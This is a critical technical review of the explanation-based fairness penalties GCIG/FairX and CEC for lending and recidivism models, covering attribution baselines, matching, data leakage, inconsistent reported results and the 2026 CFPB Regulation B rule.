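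The unfairness to be detected is what Popoola and Sheppard call Regime B, in which matched people get the same decision through different reasoning. They give the example of a lender who assesses men mainly on their credit scores and women mainly on their employment history. Approval rates could still be equal, so comparing them would not reveal the difference.

CEC detects the double standard that GCIG missed. With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the attributions are (3, 0, 0) for the input (3, 1, 0) from group 0 and about (2, 0.33, −1.33) for the input (3, 1, 1) from group 1, which gives a score of 0.30. A model that used fixed weights for x₁ and x₂ and ignored x₃ would score 0 for this pair.

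### What the theorem assumes

Popoola and Sheppard justify the shared baseline with a theorem called "Baseline Consistency Isolates Discrimination". According to the theorem, the attributions of matched people x and x̃ for feature k differ by approximately (xₖ − x̃ₖ) times the gradient at x, because the baseline cancels.

The theorem assumes that the gradient for feature k stays roughly constant along the line from the baseline to each person. Both lines start at the same baseline, so the gradient must be roughly the same for both people, and the proof uses the first person's gradient for both. This assumption rules out a model that weighs the feature differently for the two people, which is what CEC is supposed to detect.

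Without the assumption, let g and g̃ be the average gradients for feature k along the two lines. Then, for any model,

$$\mathrm{IG}_k(x;b)-\mathrm{IG}_k(\tilde x;b)=(x_k-\tilde x_k)\,g+(\tilde x_k-b_k)(g-\tilde g).$$

Any difference in weighting appears in the last term, which depends on the baseline. Suppose the average gradients for income are 1 for the first applicant and 1.5 for the second, with income in thousands of dollars. With a baseline of 50, incomes of 60 and 62 give attributions of 10 and 18. The difference is −8, of which −2 comes from the incomes and −6 from the unequal gradients. The −6 is the second applicant's distance from the baseline, 12, times the difference in gradients, −0.5. If that applicant's income were equal to the baseline, this term would be zero even though the gradients differ.

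Unequal gradients do not prove that a model applies a double standard. The function f(x) = min(x, 1) applies the same rule to everyone, but its gradient is 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 2. In a non-linear model, gradients can differ in this way between two members of the same group, yet Popoola and Sheppard describe unequal gradients between two matched people as the model weighing a feature differently "across groups".

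### Normalisation brings the baseline back

In a linear model, the gradients are equal and the baseline cancels, but only before CEC normalises the attributions. For example, a model with weights (1, 1) gives two matched people at (3, 1) and (1, 3) the same logit of 4.

| Baseline | Attributions at (3, 1) | Attributions at (1, 3) | CEC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, −10) | (13, 11) | (11, 13) | 0.08 |
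| (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.45 |
| (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |

In every row, the model is even-handed and its raw attributions differ by (2, −2), but the score ranges from near its minimum to its maximum. With the baseline (0, 0), the model scores higher than the model with the double standard did in the earlier example.

The reason is that the score satisfies

$$\Delta\le\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert+\lVert v\rVert},$$

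with equality when u and v have the same length, as they do here. In a linear model the numerator doesn't depend on the baseline, but the denominator grows as the baseline moves away from the two people.

An even-handed model can have a positive score, as Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge. They say that the quality of the match bounds this score, but a close match guarantees a low score only if the gap between the two people is small compared with their distance from the baseline, once each feature is multiplied by its weight. From the baseline (2, 2), people at (2.01, 1.99) and (1.99, 2.01) also score 1, although they are almost identical. As with GCIG, the problem is worst for people near their group's average.

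The score can also depend on which member of the pair comes first, because the first person's group supplies the baseline. With group averages of (0, 0) and (1, −2), the pair in the table scores 0.45 when one average is the baseline and 0.29 when the other is.

Normalisation can also hide a double standard. If a model halves the credit that one group gets for every qualification, two matched people might have attributions of (3, 1) and (1.5, 0.5). These point in the same direction, so the CEC score is 0. Comparing the logits would show the difference.

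### How alike are the matched people?

Even the nearest match may not be close. With ten independent, normally distributed financial features and 2,500 candidates, the nearest candidate to a typical person would be about 1.7 standard deviations away, compared with about 4.5 for a random candidate. The artificial dataset that Popoola and Sheppard use has roughly these numbers of features and candidates.

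Matched people can also differ freely in any feature outside the financial list. Suppose both earn $60,000, the baseline income is $50,000, and a linear model gives income a weight of 0.1 per $1,000. The model also adds 1 for living in a certain district, and 30 per cent of the first person's group live there. If only one of the two lives there, their attributions for income and district are (1, 0.7) and (1, −0.3), and their score is 0.44, even though the model uses the same weights for both.

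Most of this kind of difference may have nothing to do with group membership. For an unmatched feature with standard deviation s in both groups, a gap of D between the group averages, and no correlation with the matching features, the average squared difference within a pair is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_j-\tilde x_j)^2\big]=2s^2+D^2 .$$

The 2s² comes from ordinary variation between individuals. With D = 0.5s, the gap in Popoola and Sheppard's artificial proxies, the total is 2.25s², with only 0.25s² of it from the group gap. A pure noise feature has no group gap, so its total is 2s². Before normalisation, CEC in a linear model therefore penalises a given squared weight only 12.5 per cent more on such a proxy than on noise. GCIG's closed form does not penalise the noise feature.

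As a simple control for this, an auditor could also match each person with someone from their own group and subtract the resulting score. If the scores use squared differences and are subtracted before normalisation, the 2s² would cancel, leaving D², the part associated with the group.

### The case for penalising proxies

GCIG's difference is not a valid measure of double standards, but it might be worth reducing for another reason. Suppose that past discrimination has kept members of one group in poorer districts, and a lender's model subtracts points for living there. The model applies the same weight to everyone, so it has no double standard, but members of that group still lose points because of past discrimination. If that is the harm, the remedy is to rely less on the district, which the unnormalised GCIG penalty encourages.

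This is close to how Popoola and Sheppard defend GCIG in their survey. On this view, the gap between the baselines is the target and should not be removed. A low penalty then means that the model relies little on features whose averages differ between groups. That is useful to know, but it doesn't mean that the model reasons the same way about everyone.

GCIG penalises income in the same way as the district, even if the lender can justify using income but not the district. One possible compromise, based on CEC's financial list, is to apply the unnormalised GCIG penalty only to features outside the list. The developer would then have to decide openly which features are legitimate.

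### Different treatment and unequal effect

American discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a group without a legitimate justification. Judging men on credit scores and women on employment history is disparate treatment. Giving everyone's district the same weight can have a disparate impact, but it is disparate treatment only if the lender deliberately uses district as a stand-in for race.

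Popoola and Sheppard write that the ban on applying different underwriting standards to different groups "maps precisely onto Regime B". This claim is too strong, because the even-handed models above can produce the same decisions with high CEC scores. A high score may be a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the lender treated anyone differently because of a protected characteristic.

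GCIG is closer to disparate impact, because it responds to neutral features that differ between groups, but it is not a test for that either. The penalty can be positive even when the features' effects cancel and the groups have equal average scores, and it does not depend on whether the lender has a good reason to use a feature. Under the old commentary on Regulation B, a practice with a disparate impact was lawful if it met a legitimate business need and no less disparate practice could reasonably meet that need equally well.

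The CFPB removed this disparate-impact test in April 2026 because, in its view, the Act's wording doesn't support it. Under its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), neutral criteria breach the Act only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of protected characteristics. On the CFPB's reading, a model that learns to rely on a district because it predicts default is lawful if nobody intended the district as a proxy for race.

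Opponents of the change told the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove for automated credit models. The agency replied that disparate-treatment claims can still cover proxies and pretexts, and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice.

Other laws still allow disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) concludes that many mortgage lenders therefore still face them. It predicts that the rule will matter most for credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some business lending. The rule does not affect state laws that recognise disparate impact.

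The federal change may not last. Fair-housing groups and others sued on 27 May, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The rule took effect on 21 July, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations filed another challenge on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

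Using GCIG could itself raise a legal question. The finished model gives two applicants with identical features the same score, but the developer has used group membership to choose its weights. The CFPB objects to disparate-impact liability partly because such liability can push lenders to base decisions on protected characteristics to reduce disparities. It also declined requests to confirm in the regulation that lenders may keep evaluating the demographic impact of their policies. It is unclear how the CFPB would regard a training penalty based on group averages.

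### Two measures without group baselines

EDiff, the measure by Germino and colleagues that switches a person's protected attribute, uses SHAP values. According to Popoola and Sheppard, it computes them during training with FastSHAP. FastSHAP is a second neural network that learns to predict SHAP values, so its errors can affect the result.

EDiff is the closest of these measures to disparate treatment, because it tests whether the protected attribute itself changes the explanation. In a linear model with a column for sex and one reference sample for everyone, switching sex changes only the attribution to that column. If sex interacts with income in the model, the attribution to income changes too.

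However, if the model has no column for sex, there is nothing to switch, so EDiff is zero no matter how heavily the model relies on proxies. This is normal in American lending. Under the CFPB commentary, a statistically sound credit-scoring system may include age, with restrictions, but no other protected characteristic. EDiff would therefore be zero, and look reassuring, for every compliant model that also leaves out age.

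GPF_FAE is the test that Wang and colleagues applied to matched defendants in the COMPAS data. It measures the distance between the distributions of SHAP values in the two matched sets of people, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It then shuffles people between the sets many times to find how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large, and reports that frequency as a p-value.

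GPF_FAE handles ordinary variation between individuals better than CEC does. Suppose matched people differ at random, so that women have the higher value of a feature in half of the pairs and men in the other half. CEC turns each difference into a positive score and averages the scores, so the differences don't cancel out. GPF_FAE compares the two sets as a whole, and their distributions stay similar despite the random differences.

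But a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference, and with enough people even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. GPF_FAE can also respond to an even-handed model, because matched sets that still differ on a proxy will have different attributions for that proxy.

| Measure | What changes between the explanations | Result for an even-handed linear model without the protected attribute |
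|---|---|---|
| GCIG, not normalised | The baseline | Positive if the model uses a feature whose group averages differ |
| CEC | The person | Usually positive, because matches are imperfect |
| EDiff | The protected attribute | Always zero |
| GPF_FAE | The set of people | Significant if the matched sets differ enough |

### Can explanations establish fairness?

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck et al., 2024) reviewed 175 articles and identified seven typical claims about how explanations promote fairness. The claims were often vague, lacked an ethical justification or did not fit what the methods could do. Deck and colleagues want authors to specify which explanation method they mean, which kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and who benefits. For GCIG and CEC, the weak point is how they serve fairness, because a difference in attributions need not come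 from a difference in reasoning.

Popoola and Sheppard are just as sceptical about explanations computed after training. In their survey, they cite experiments in which researchers manipulated SHAP and another explanation method to hide discrimination, and they call such methods "structurally incapable" of certifying procedural fairness. They see training-time penalties such as GCIG as a different approach because these change the model itself.

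A related weakness of training on explanations is that it can change a model's explanations without changing any decision. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of one group own their homes and 30 per cent rent, while in the other group 30 per cent own and 60 per cent rent. A model gives owners and renters 2 points each. A homeowner's attributions to the two housing columns are (0.8, −0.6) with the first group's average as the baseline and (1.4, −1.2) with the second's. Adding the term −4 × owner × renter to the logit leaves all the scores the same, because the term is again zero for every real person. But the homeowner's attributions become (0.56, 0.36) with either baseline, so the GCIG penalty for this person falls to zero. The same happens for every renter.

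Training with GCIG favours changes like this one because they lower the penalty without changing any prediction, so the prediction loss stays the same. A lower penalty after training is therefore weak evidence of fairer reasoning unless a measure that the training did not target also improves.

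## What have the experiments with these penalties shown?

In the published experiments, FairX and CEC lower the explanation scores they penalise, usually with little loss of accuracy. That alone is weak evidence of fairer reasoning, and the other evidence has serious problems. Two of the datasets may contain columns that reveal the label, several reported figures contradict each other, and CEC's most important result probably comes from a model that approved every applicant.

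### FairX on four datasets

Popoola and Sheppard tested FairX on German Credit (1,000 loans), COMPAS (6,172 defendants), Adult, and Bank Marketing, which records whether 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank agreed to open a deposit. They used six comparison methods:

- an ordinary network with no fairness penalty
- Disparate Impact Remover, which alters the features so that their distributions are similar in both groups
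- Hardt and colleagues' method, which gives each group its own decision threshold
- Agarwal and colleagues' "reductions" method, which combines several classifiers trained with different costs for errors
- adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess each person's group from the first network's output
- a Lagrangian method, which penalises gaps in true and false positive rates and adjusts the penalty during training.

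The tests used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. They measured accuracy by F1, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the ordinary network and the second is for FairX.

| Dataset | GCIG score | F1 | Equalised-odds gap |
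|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.830 → 0.833 | 0.333 → 0.120 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.967 → 0.967 | 0.023 → 0.023 |
| Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.669 → 0.676 | 0.142 → 0.141 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.538 → 0.534 | 0.076 → 0.062 |

FairX had the lowest GCIG score on every dataset, 65 to 82 per cent below the ordinary network's, and F1 barely changed. None of the comparison methods was designed to lower that score.

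The effect on outcomes was less consistent. FairX had the smallest equalised-odds gap on German Credit, but the gap did not change on COMPAS or Adult, even though FairX penalises it directly. The reductions method cut the gap on Adult to 0.061 but also lowered F1 by 0.042.

Across 140 trained models, the GCIG score correlated only weakly with the equalised-odds gap (r = 0.244, p = 0.004). The gap therefore accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the score, and Popoola and Sheppard take this as evidence that the two measures capture partly different things. That is plausible, but the correlation is hard to interpret because it pools datasets whose own correlations range from r = −0.117 on COMPAS to r = 0.383 on German Credit. It also includes 20 FairX models, which were trained to lower both measures. On German Credit, the seven methods' average scores and average gaps correlate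 at 0.65, but the correlation falls to 0.06 without FairX.

On COMPAS, Popoola and Sheppard also ran an ablation, training the network with parts of the loss removed. With no penalty, the GCIG score was 0.030. The equalised-odds penalty alone raised it to 0.034, the GCIG penalty alone lowered it to 0.028, and both together lowered it to 0.023. They conclude that the two penalties work better together. However, they report no standard deviations for the ablation, and in the main experiment FairX's score on COMPAS had a standard deviation of 0.006 across folds, about as large as most of these differences.

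The ordinary network's score on COMPAS also differs between the two experiments. It is 0.193 in the main experiment and 0.030 in the ablation, which is lower than FairX's score of 0.034 in the main experiment. The conflicting definitions of the disparity might partly explain the difference. A change of scale can't explain all of it, because it would leave the percentage reduction the same, and the reduction is 82 per cent in the main experiment and 23 per cent in the ablation. The survey by Popoola and Sheppard quotes both reductions without comment.

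The ablation's AUC for the equalised-odds penalty alone also looks like a misprint. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The reported AUC falls from 0.981 to 0.800 with this penalty, while F1 stays at 0.974. If about half of the labels are positive, an F1 of 0.974 implies an AUC above 0.9.

### COMPAS predictions that look too good

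An F1 of 0.967 on COMPAS is suspiciously high, because models usually predict rearrest within two years correctly for only about two-thirds of the people in this dataset. The equalised-odds gap of 0.023 is suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues' network had a gap of 0.193, even though their averaging convention gives lower figures than Popoola and Sheppard's.

One possible explanation is that the inputs included information recorded after the rearrest. According to *Fairness in Forecasting of Observations of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022), the COMPAS file gives the new charge and the number of days until rearrest for people with a positive label. A model given either column could read the label directly from it.

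*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a review of the data that fairness researchers use, also warns of redundant columns in the file and of leakage from recidivism rates that vary artificially over time. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica, the news organisation that compiled the data, tracked arrests until the end of March 2016 for people screened as late as December 2014. Nobody screened in the last nine months of 2014 could therefore be followed for two full years, which helps to explain the artificial variation in the rates.

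Popoola and Sheppard say they used 18 COMPAS features but do not list them, so the leak is an inference, though their results fit it well. Five of the seven methods, including FairX, have exactly the same F1 (0.967 ± 0.003) and the same equalised-odds gap (0.023 ± 0.016). These models probably made the same decisions about almost everyone, as they would if one column revealed the label.

Popoola and Sheppard instead note that the GCIG scores of these models range from 0.034 to 0.193 despite the identical gaps, and argue that equal error rates can hide different reasoning. But if there is a leak, the GCIG score largely leaves out the column that determines the predictions. Suppose a column is 1 for everyone who was rearrested and 0 for everyone else. Everyone with a positive label has a 1 in this column, so the average for each group, which serves as the baseline, is also 1. The column gets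 an attribution of 0 even though it determines the prediction. Normalisation then scales up the small attributions of the other features, and the GCIG score compares those. An 82 per cent reduction in the score could therefore leave the basis for the model's decisions unchanged.

The same researchers have reported near-perfect results on recidivism elsewhere. In *MESD* (2026), Popoola and Sheppard give an AUC of 0.998 for a dataset that they call "Recidivism" and describe as almost perfectly separable. In *GESD*, they give 0.99. Neither paper identifies the dataset as COMPAS. A simple check would be to train a model on each column alone and investigate any column that predicts the label almost perfectly.

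### CEC on four datasets

Popoola and Sheppard tested CEC against the same six methods on German Credit, Adult, an artificial dataset, and 2024 mortgage records collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They left out FairX.

As well as the average CEC score, the paper reports the share of people with "hidden bias" (Regime B), where the decision is the same but the reasoning differs. It doesn't state how far apart two explanations must be to count as different, so these percentages are hard to interpret. The table again compares the ordinary network with the network trained on the new penalty. The equalised-odds gap here is the larger of the two differences in error rates, so it isn't comparable with the gap in the FairX table.

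| Dataset | CEC score | Hidden bias | F1 | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.559 → 0.208 | 68% → 17% | 0.826 → 0.815 | 0.210 → 0.018 |
| Adult | 0.478 → 0.083 | 68% → 1% | 0.678 → 0.656 | 0.124 → 0.062 |
| Artificial | 0.293 → 0.275 | 39% → 30% | 0.937 → 0.951 | 0.049 → 0.019 |
| Mortgages | 0.360 → 0.159 | 51% → 1% | 0.989 → 0.968 | 0.006 → 0.008 |

The clearest success was on the Adult dataset, where the CEC score fell by 83 per cent and the equalised-odds gap halved, while F1 fell by 0.022 and AUC by 0.031. The loss also includes an equalised-odds penalty, which alone may account for the smaller gap.

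Popoola and Sheppard also checked, for each fold of each dataset, whether any method beat another on F1, the equalised-odds gap and the CEC score at once. No method beat CEC on all three in any of the 20 tests. But a model with the lowest CEC score can't be beaten on all three, so this result mostly repeats the finding that CEC lowers the CEC score. They acknowledge that their method has a "structural advantage" in this comparison.

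For mortgages, the score after training with CEC is 0.26 in the text but 0.159 in the table. These are reductions of 28 and 56 per cent from the starting score of 0.360. Popoola and Sheppard attribute the "smaller relative improvement" on mortgages to modern regulation, which they think has already removed the most obvious bias. But if the table is right, the improvement is close to the 63 per cent on German Credit, so there is little difference to explain.

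Some of the standard deviations are impossible as well. The table gives CEC an AUC of 0.995 ± 0.078 on the mortgage data. An AUC can't exceed 1, so five values that average 0.995 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.012. The F1 of 0.968 ± 0.090 is also impossible, since its standard deviation can't exceed about 0.07. *MESD* contains a similar error, an AUC of 0.998 ± 0.017.

The ordinary network's AUC of 0.998 on mortgages raises the same suspicion as the COMPAS results. Mortgage records include fields that lenders fill in only after deciding, such as the reason for a refusal. The paper lists the features used for matching but not all the inputs, so it is unclear whether the network was given these fields. The ordinary network's equalised-odds gap is also only 0.006, so the dataset can't show much about reducing unequal outcomes.

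German Credit is a poor test for another reason. Popoola and Sheppard use gender as the protected attribute and link the high CEC scores to gendered lending and employment in 1990s Germany. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, the loans date from 1973 to 1975, and nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the data. Single men share a code with women who were married, separated or divorced, although the original documentation suggested otherwise. The two groups in the experiment are therefore not men and women, and the historical explanation has little support.

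### A model that approves everyone

Popoola and Sheppard suggest that consistent reasoning "naturally promotes" fair outcomes and that procedural fairness may be the more fundamental goal. Their evidence is an ablation on the German Credit dataset.

| Training loss | F1 | Equalised-odds gap | CEC score | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.8205 | 0.2615 | 0.578 | 70.5% |
| Prediction + equalised odds | 0.8401 | 0.3460 | 0.570 | 71.4% |
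| Prediction + CEC | 0.8235 | 0.0000 | 0.233 | 21.0% |
| All three | 0.8352 | 0.0696 | 0.236 | 23.3% |

In the third row, the CEC penalty appears to eliminate the equalised-odds gap without any help from the equalised-odds penalty. A model that approved every applicant would get the same result. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) gives the ratio of good to bad borrowers in German Credit as 2.33 to 1, so 70 per cent have a positive label. Approving everyone gives a precision of 0.7 and a true positive rate of 1, and therefore

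$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.7\times 1}{0.7+1}=0.8235 .$$

The true and false positive rates are both 1 in each group, so the equalised-odds gap is exactly 0. Both figures match the third row to four decimal places.

The ablation's percentages also fit a single test set of 210 people. The four hidden-bias figures correspond to 148, 150, 44 and 49 people. With 147 positive labels, approving everyone gives an F1 of 294/357, again 0.8235.

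The paper doesn't report the number of approvals, so we can only infer that the model approved everyone. A model that refused some people could have the same F1, but its gap would be zero only if both error rates matched exactly between the two groups, which is very unlikely.

If the inference is right, the zero gap is not evidence that consistent reasoning leads to fair outcomes, because any model that approves everyone has equal error rates, whatever its explanations look like. Such a model would also be useless to a lender, since it would approve every applicant who would default.

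The other rows show that the ablation is noisy. The equalised-odds penalty, meant to reduce the gap, increased it from 0.26 to 0.35. The FairX results also count against the claim, because on Adult the GCIG score fell by 72 per cent while the equalised-odds gap stayed the same.

A sensitivity test on German Credit varied the weights of the CEC and equalised-odds penalties from 0.1 to 10. The CEC score fell sharply between weights of 0.1 and 0.5, then levelled off. The share of people with hidden bias fell from over 50 per cent at a weight of 0.1 to about 20 per cent at weights of 1 and above. Popoola and Sheppard recommend a CEC weight between 0.5 and 1, where F1 stays above 0.82. They warn that higher weights pushed the model towards "near-constant predictions".

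But an F1 of 0.82 doesn't rule out near-constant predictions at the recommended weights, because approving everyone gives an F1 of 0.8235. In the main experiment, which used a weight of 1, the CEC model's F1 was slightly lower, at 0.815, and the groups' approval rates differed by only 0.009. Its AUC of 0.693 shows that its scores still contained some information about who would repay, but its decisions may have approved nearly everyone. Reporting the share of applicants approved would show whether they did.

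FairX's F1 of 0.833 on German Credit is only 0.01 above the same benchmark of approving everyone. F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. In *MESD*, the ordinary network has an F1 of 0.519 on German Credit, although its AUC of 0.768 is slightly higher than in the CEC experiment. *MESD* probably counts defaults as positive, in which case predicting that everyone defaults gives an F1 of 0.46.

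### Hidden bias in data without a double standard

The artificial dataset should be the best test of CEC, because the researchers know how they generated the labels. It contains 10,000 people with 20 features each. Ten financial features are independent of group membership, five proxies differ between the groups by half a standard deviation, and five features are noise. The label depends only on a weighted sum of the financial features, with the same weights for everyone, plus random error.

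The ordinary network predicted these labels almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.992, so it must have come close to learning the common rule. CEC nevertheless classified 39 per cent of people as cases of hidden bias. Popoola and Sheppard describe this as moderate bias "embedded by design", but the design includes proxies while applying the same rule to everyone. The network might have put some weight on the proxies, but doing so would hardly have improved its predictions.

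Imperfect matching can account for most of the score. With ten independent features, a typical person is about 3.1 standard deviations from the average, and the nearest match is roughly 1.7 standard deviations from that person. Suppose a linear model gives all ten features the same weight, and the two people are equally far from the baseline. The CEC score is then

$$\frac{1.7}{3.1+3.1}\approx 0.27 .$$

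This rough estimate is close to the ordinary network's score of 0.293 and the CEC-trained network's 0.275. An even-handed model would score about as high as either, because matched people still differ from one another.

Popoola and Sheppard recognised this problem in *MESD*, two months before the CEC paper. They argue that explanations for different individuals should differ because their features differ. *MESD* therefore compares how stable each group's explanations are when the inputs change slightly.

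### Comparison methods with implausible results

Popoola and Sheppard also report that methods aimed at fair outcomes can make hidden bias worse. On the artificial data, the share of people affected rises from 39 per cent with the ordinary network to 98.5 per cent with Hardt and colleagues' method. Popoola and Sheppard argue that such methods force the decisions to match without also matching the explanations.

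This can't be the full explanation for Hardt and colleagues' method, which only changes the decision thresholds. The logits stay the same, so the attributions and the CEC score should too. Yet the reported CEC score rises from 0.293 to 0.601. A similar discrepancy appears in the FairX experiments on Adult, where the same method has a GCIG score of 0.248 and the ordinary network 0.191. Either the underlying networks were different or the software computed attributions for something other than the logit.

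The accuracy figures are just as odd. On the artificial data, Hardt and colleagues' method reduces F1 from 0.937 to 0.501 and widens the equalised-odds gap, which it is meant to close, from 0.049 to 0.596. Disparate Impact Remover lowers AUC from 0.992 to 0.634, although the financial features already have the same distribution in both groups and need almost no repair. On the mortgage data, these two methods and the reductions method each cut F1 from 0.989 to about 0.76 and widen the equalised-odds gap.

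Mistakes in implementation or tuning are the most likely cause. Until someone repeats these comparisons, they are poor evidence about what outcome-focused methods do to explanations, and they may make CEC look better than it would against alternatives that worked properly.

### The missing comparison between baselines

None of the experiments tests how much the choice of baseline matters, although it is the main difference between the two penalties. For CEC, researchers could train the same network three times with the same penalty and change only the baseline:

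- a global baseline, the average of the whole training set, for everyone
- a shared baseline, the average for the first person's group and label, for both members of a pair (the existing method)
- a group baseline, the average for each person's own group and label.

Popoola and Sheppard reject group baselines on theoretical grounds but don't train a model with them. If all three versions produced similar models, the argument for a shared baseline would matter little in practice.

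GCIG needs a different control, because with a single baseline its two explanations are identical and the penalty is always zero. Researchers could keep the gaps between the two group averages but assign them to the wrong features. For example, the baselines might differ on age by as many standard deviations as the groups differ on income. If training with these scrambled baselines reduced the equalised-odds gap as much as training with the real group averages, the benefit would not come from information about the groups. A penalty on all squared weights would be another control, since GCIG without normalisation penalises squared weights in a linear model.

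Each method also needs testing on measures it doesn't train on. The published experiments don't report CEC scores for FairX models or GCIG scores for CEC models, and they don't apply EDiff or GPF_FAE to either kind of model. Researchers could also build artificial models with a known double standard and check whether each measure detects it without flagging models that have none.

No one appears to have independently replicated either penalty. Popoola and Sheppard provide code and data for *GESD*, but there seems to be no public code for FairX or CEC, and their survey restates the FairX results without a new test. Releasing that code would answer several open questions, including which columns the COMPAS and mortgage models used, which version of the GCIG score the experiments computed, and how many German Credit applicants the CEC model refused.
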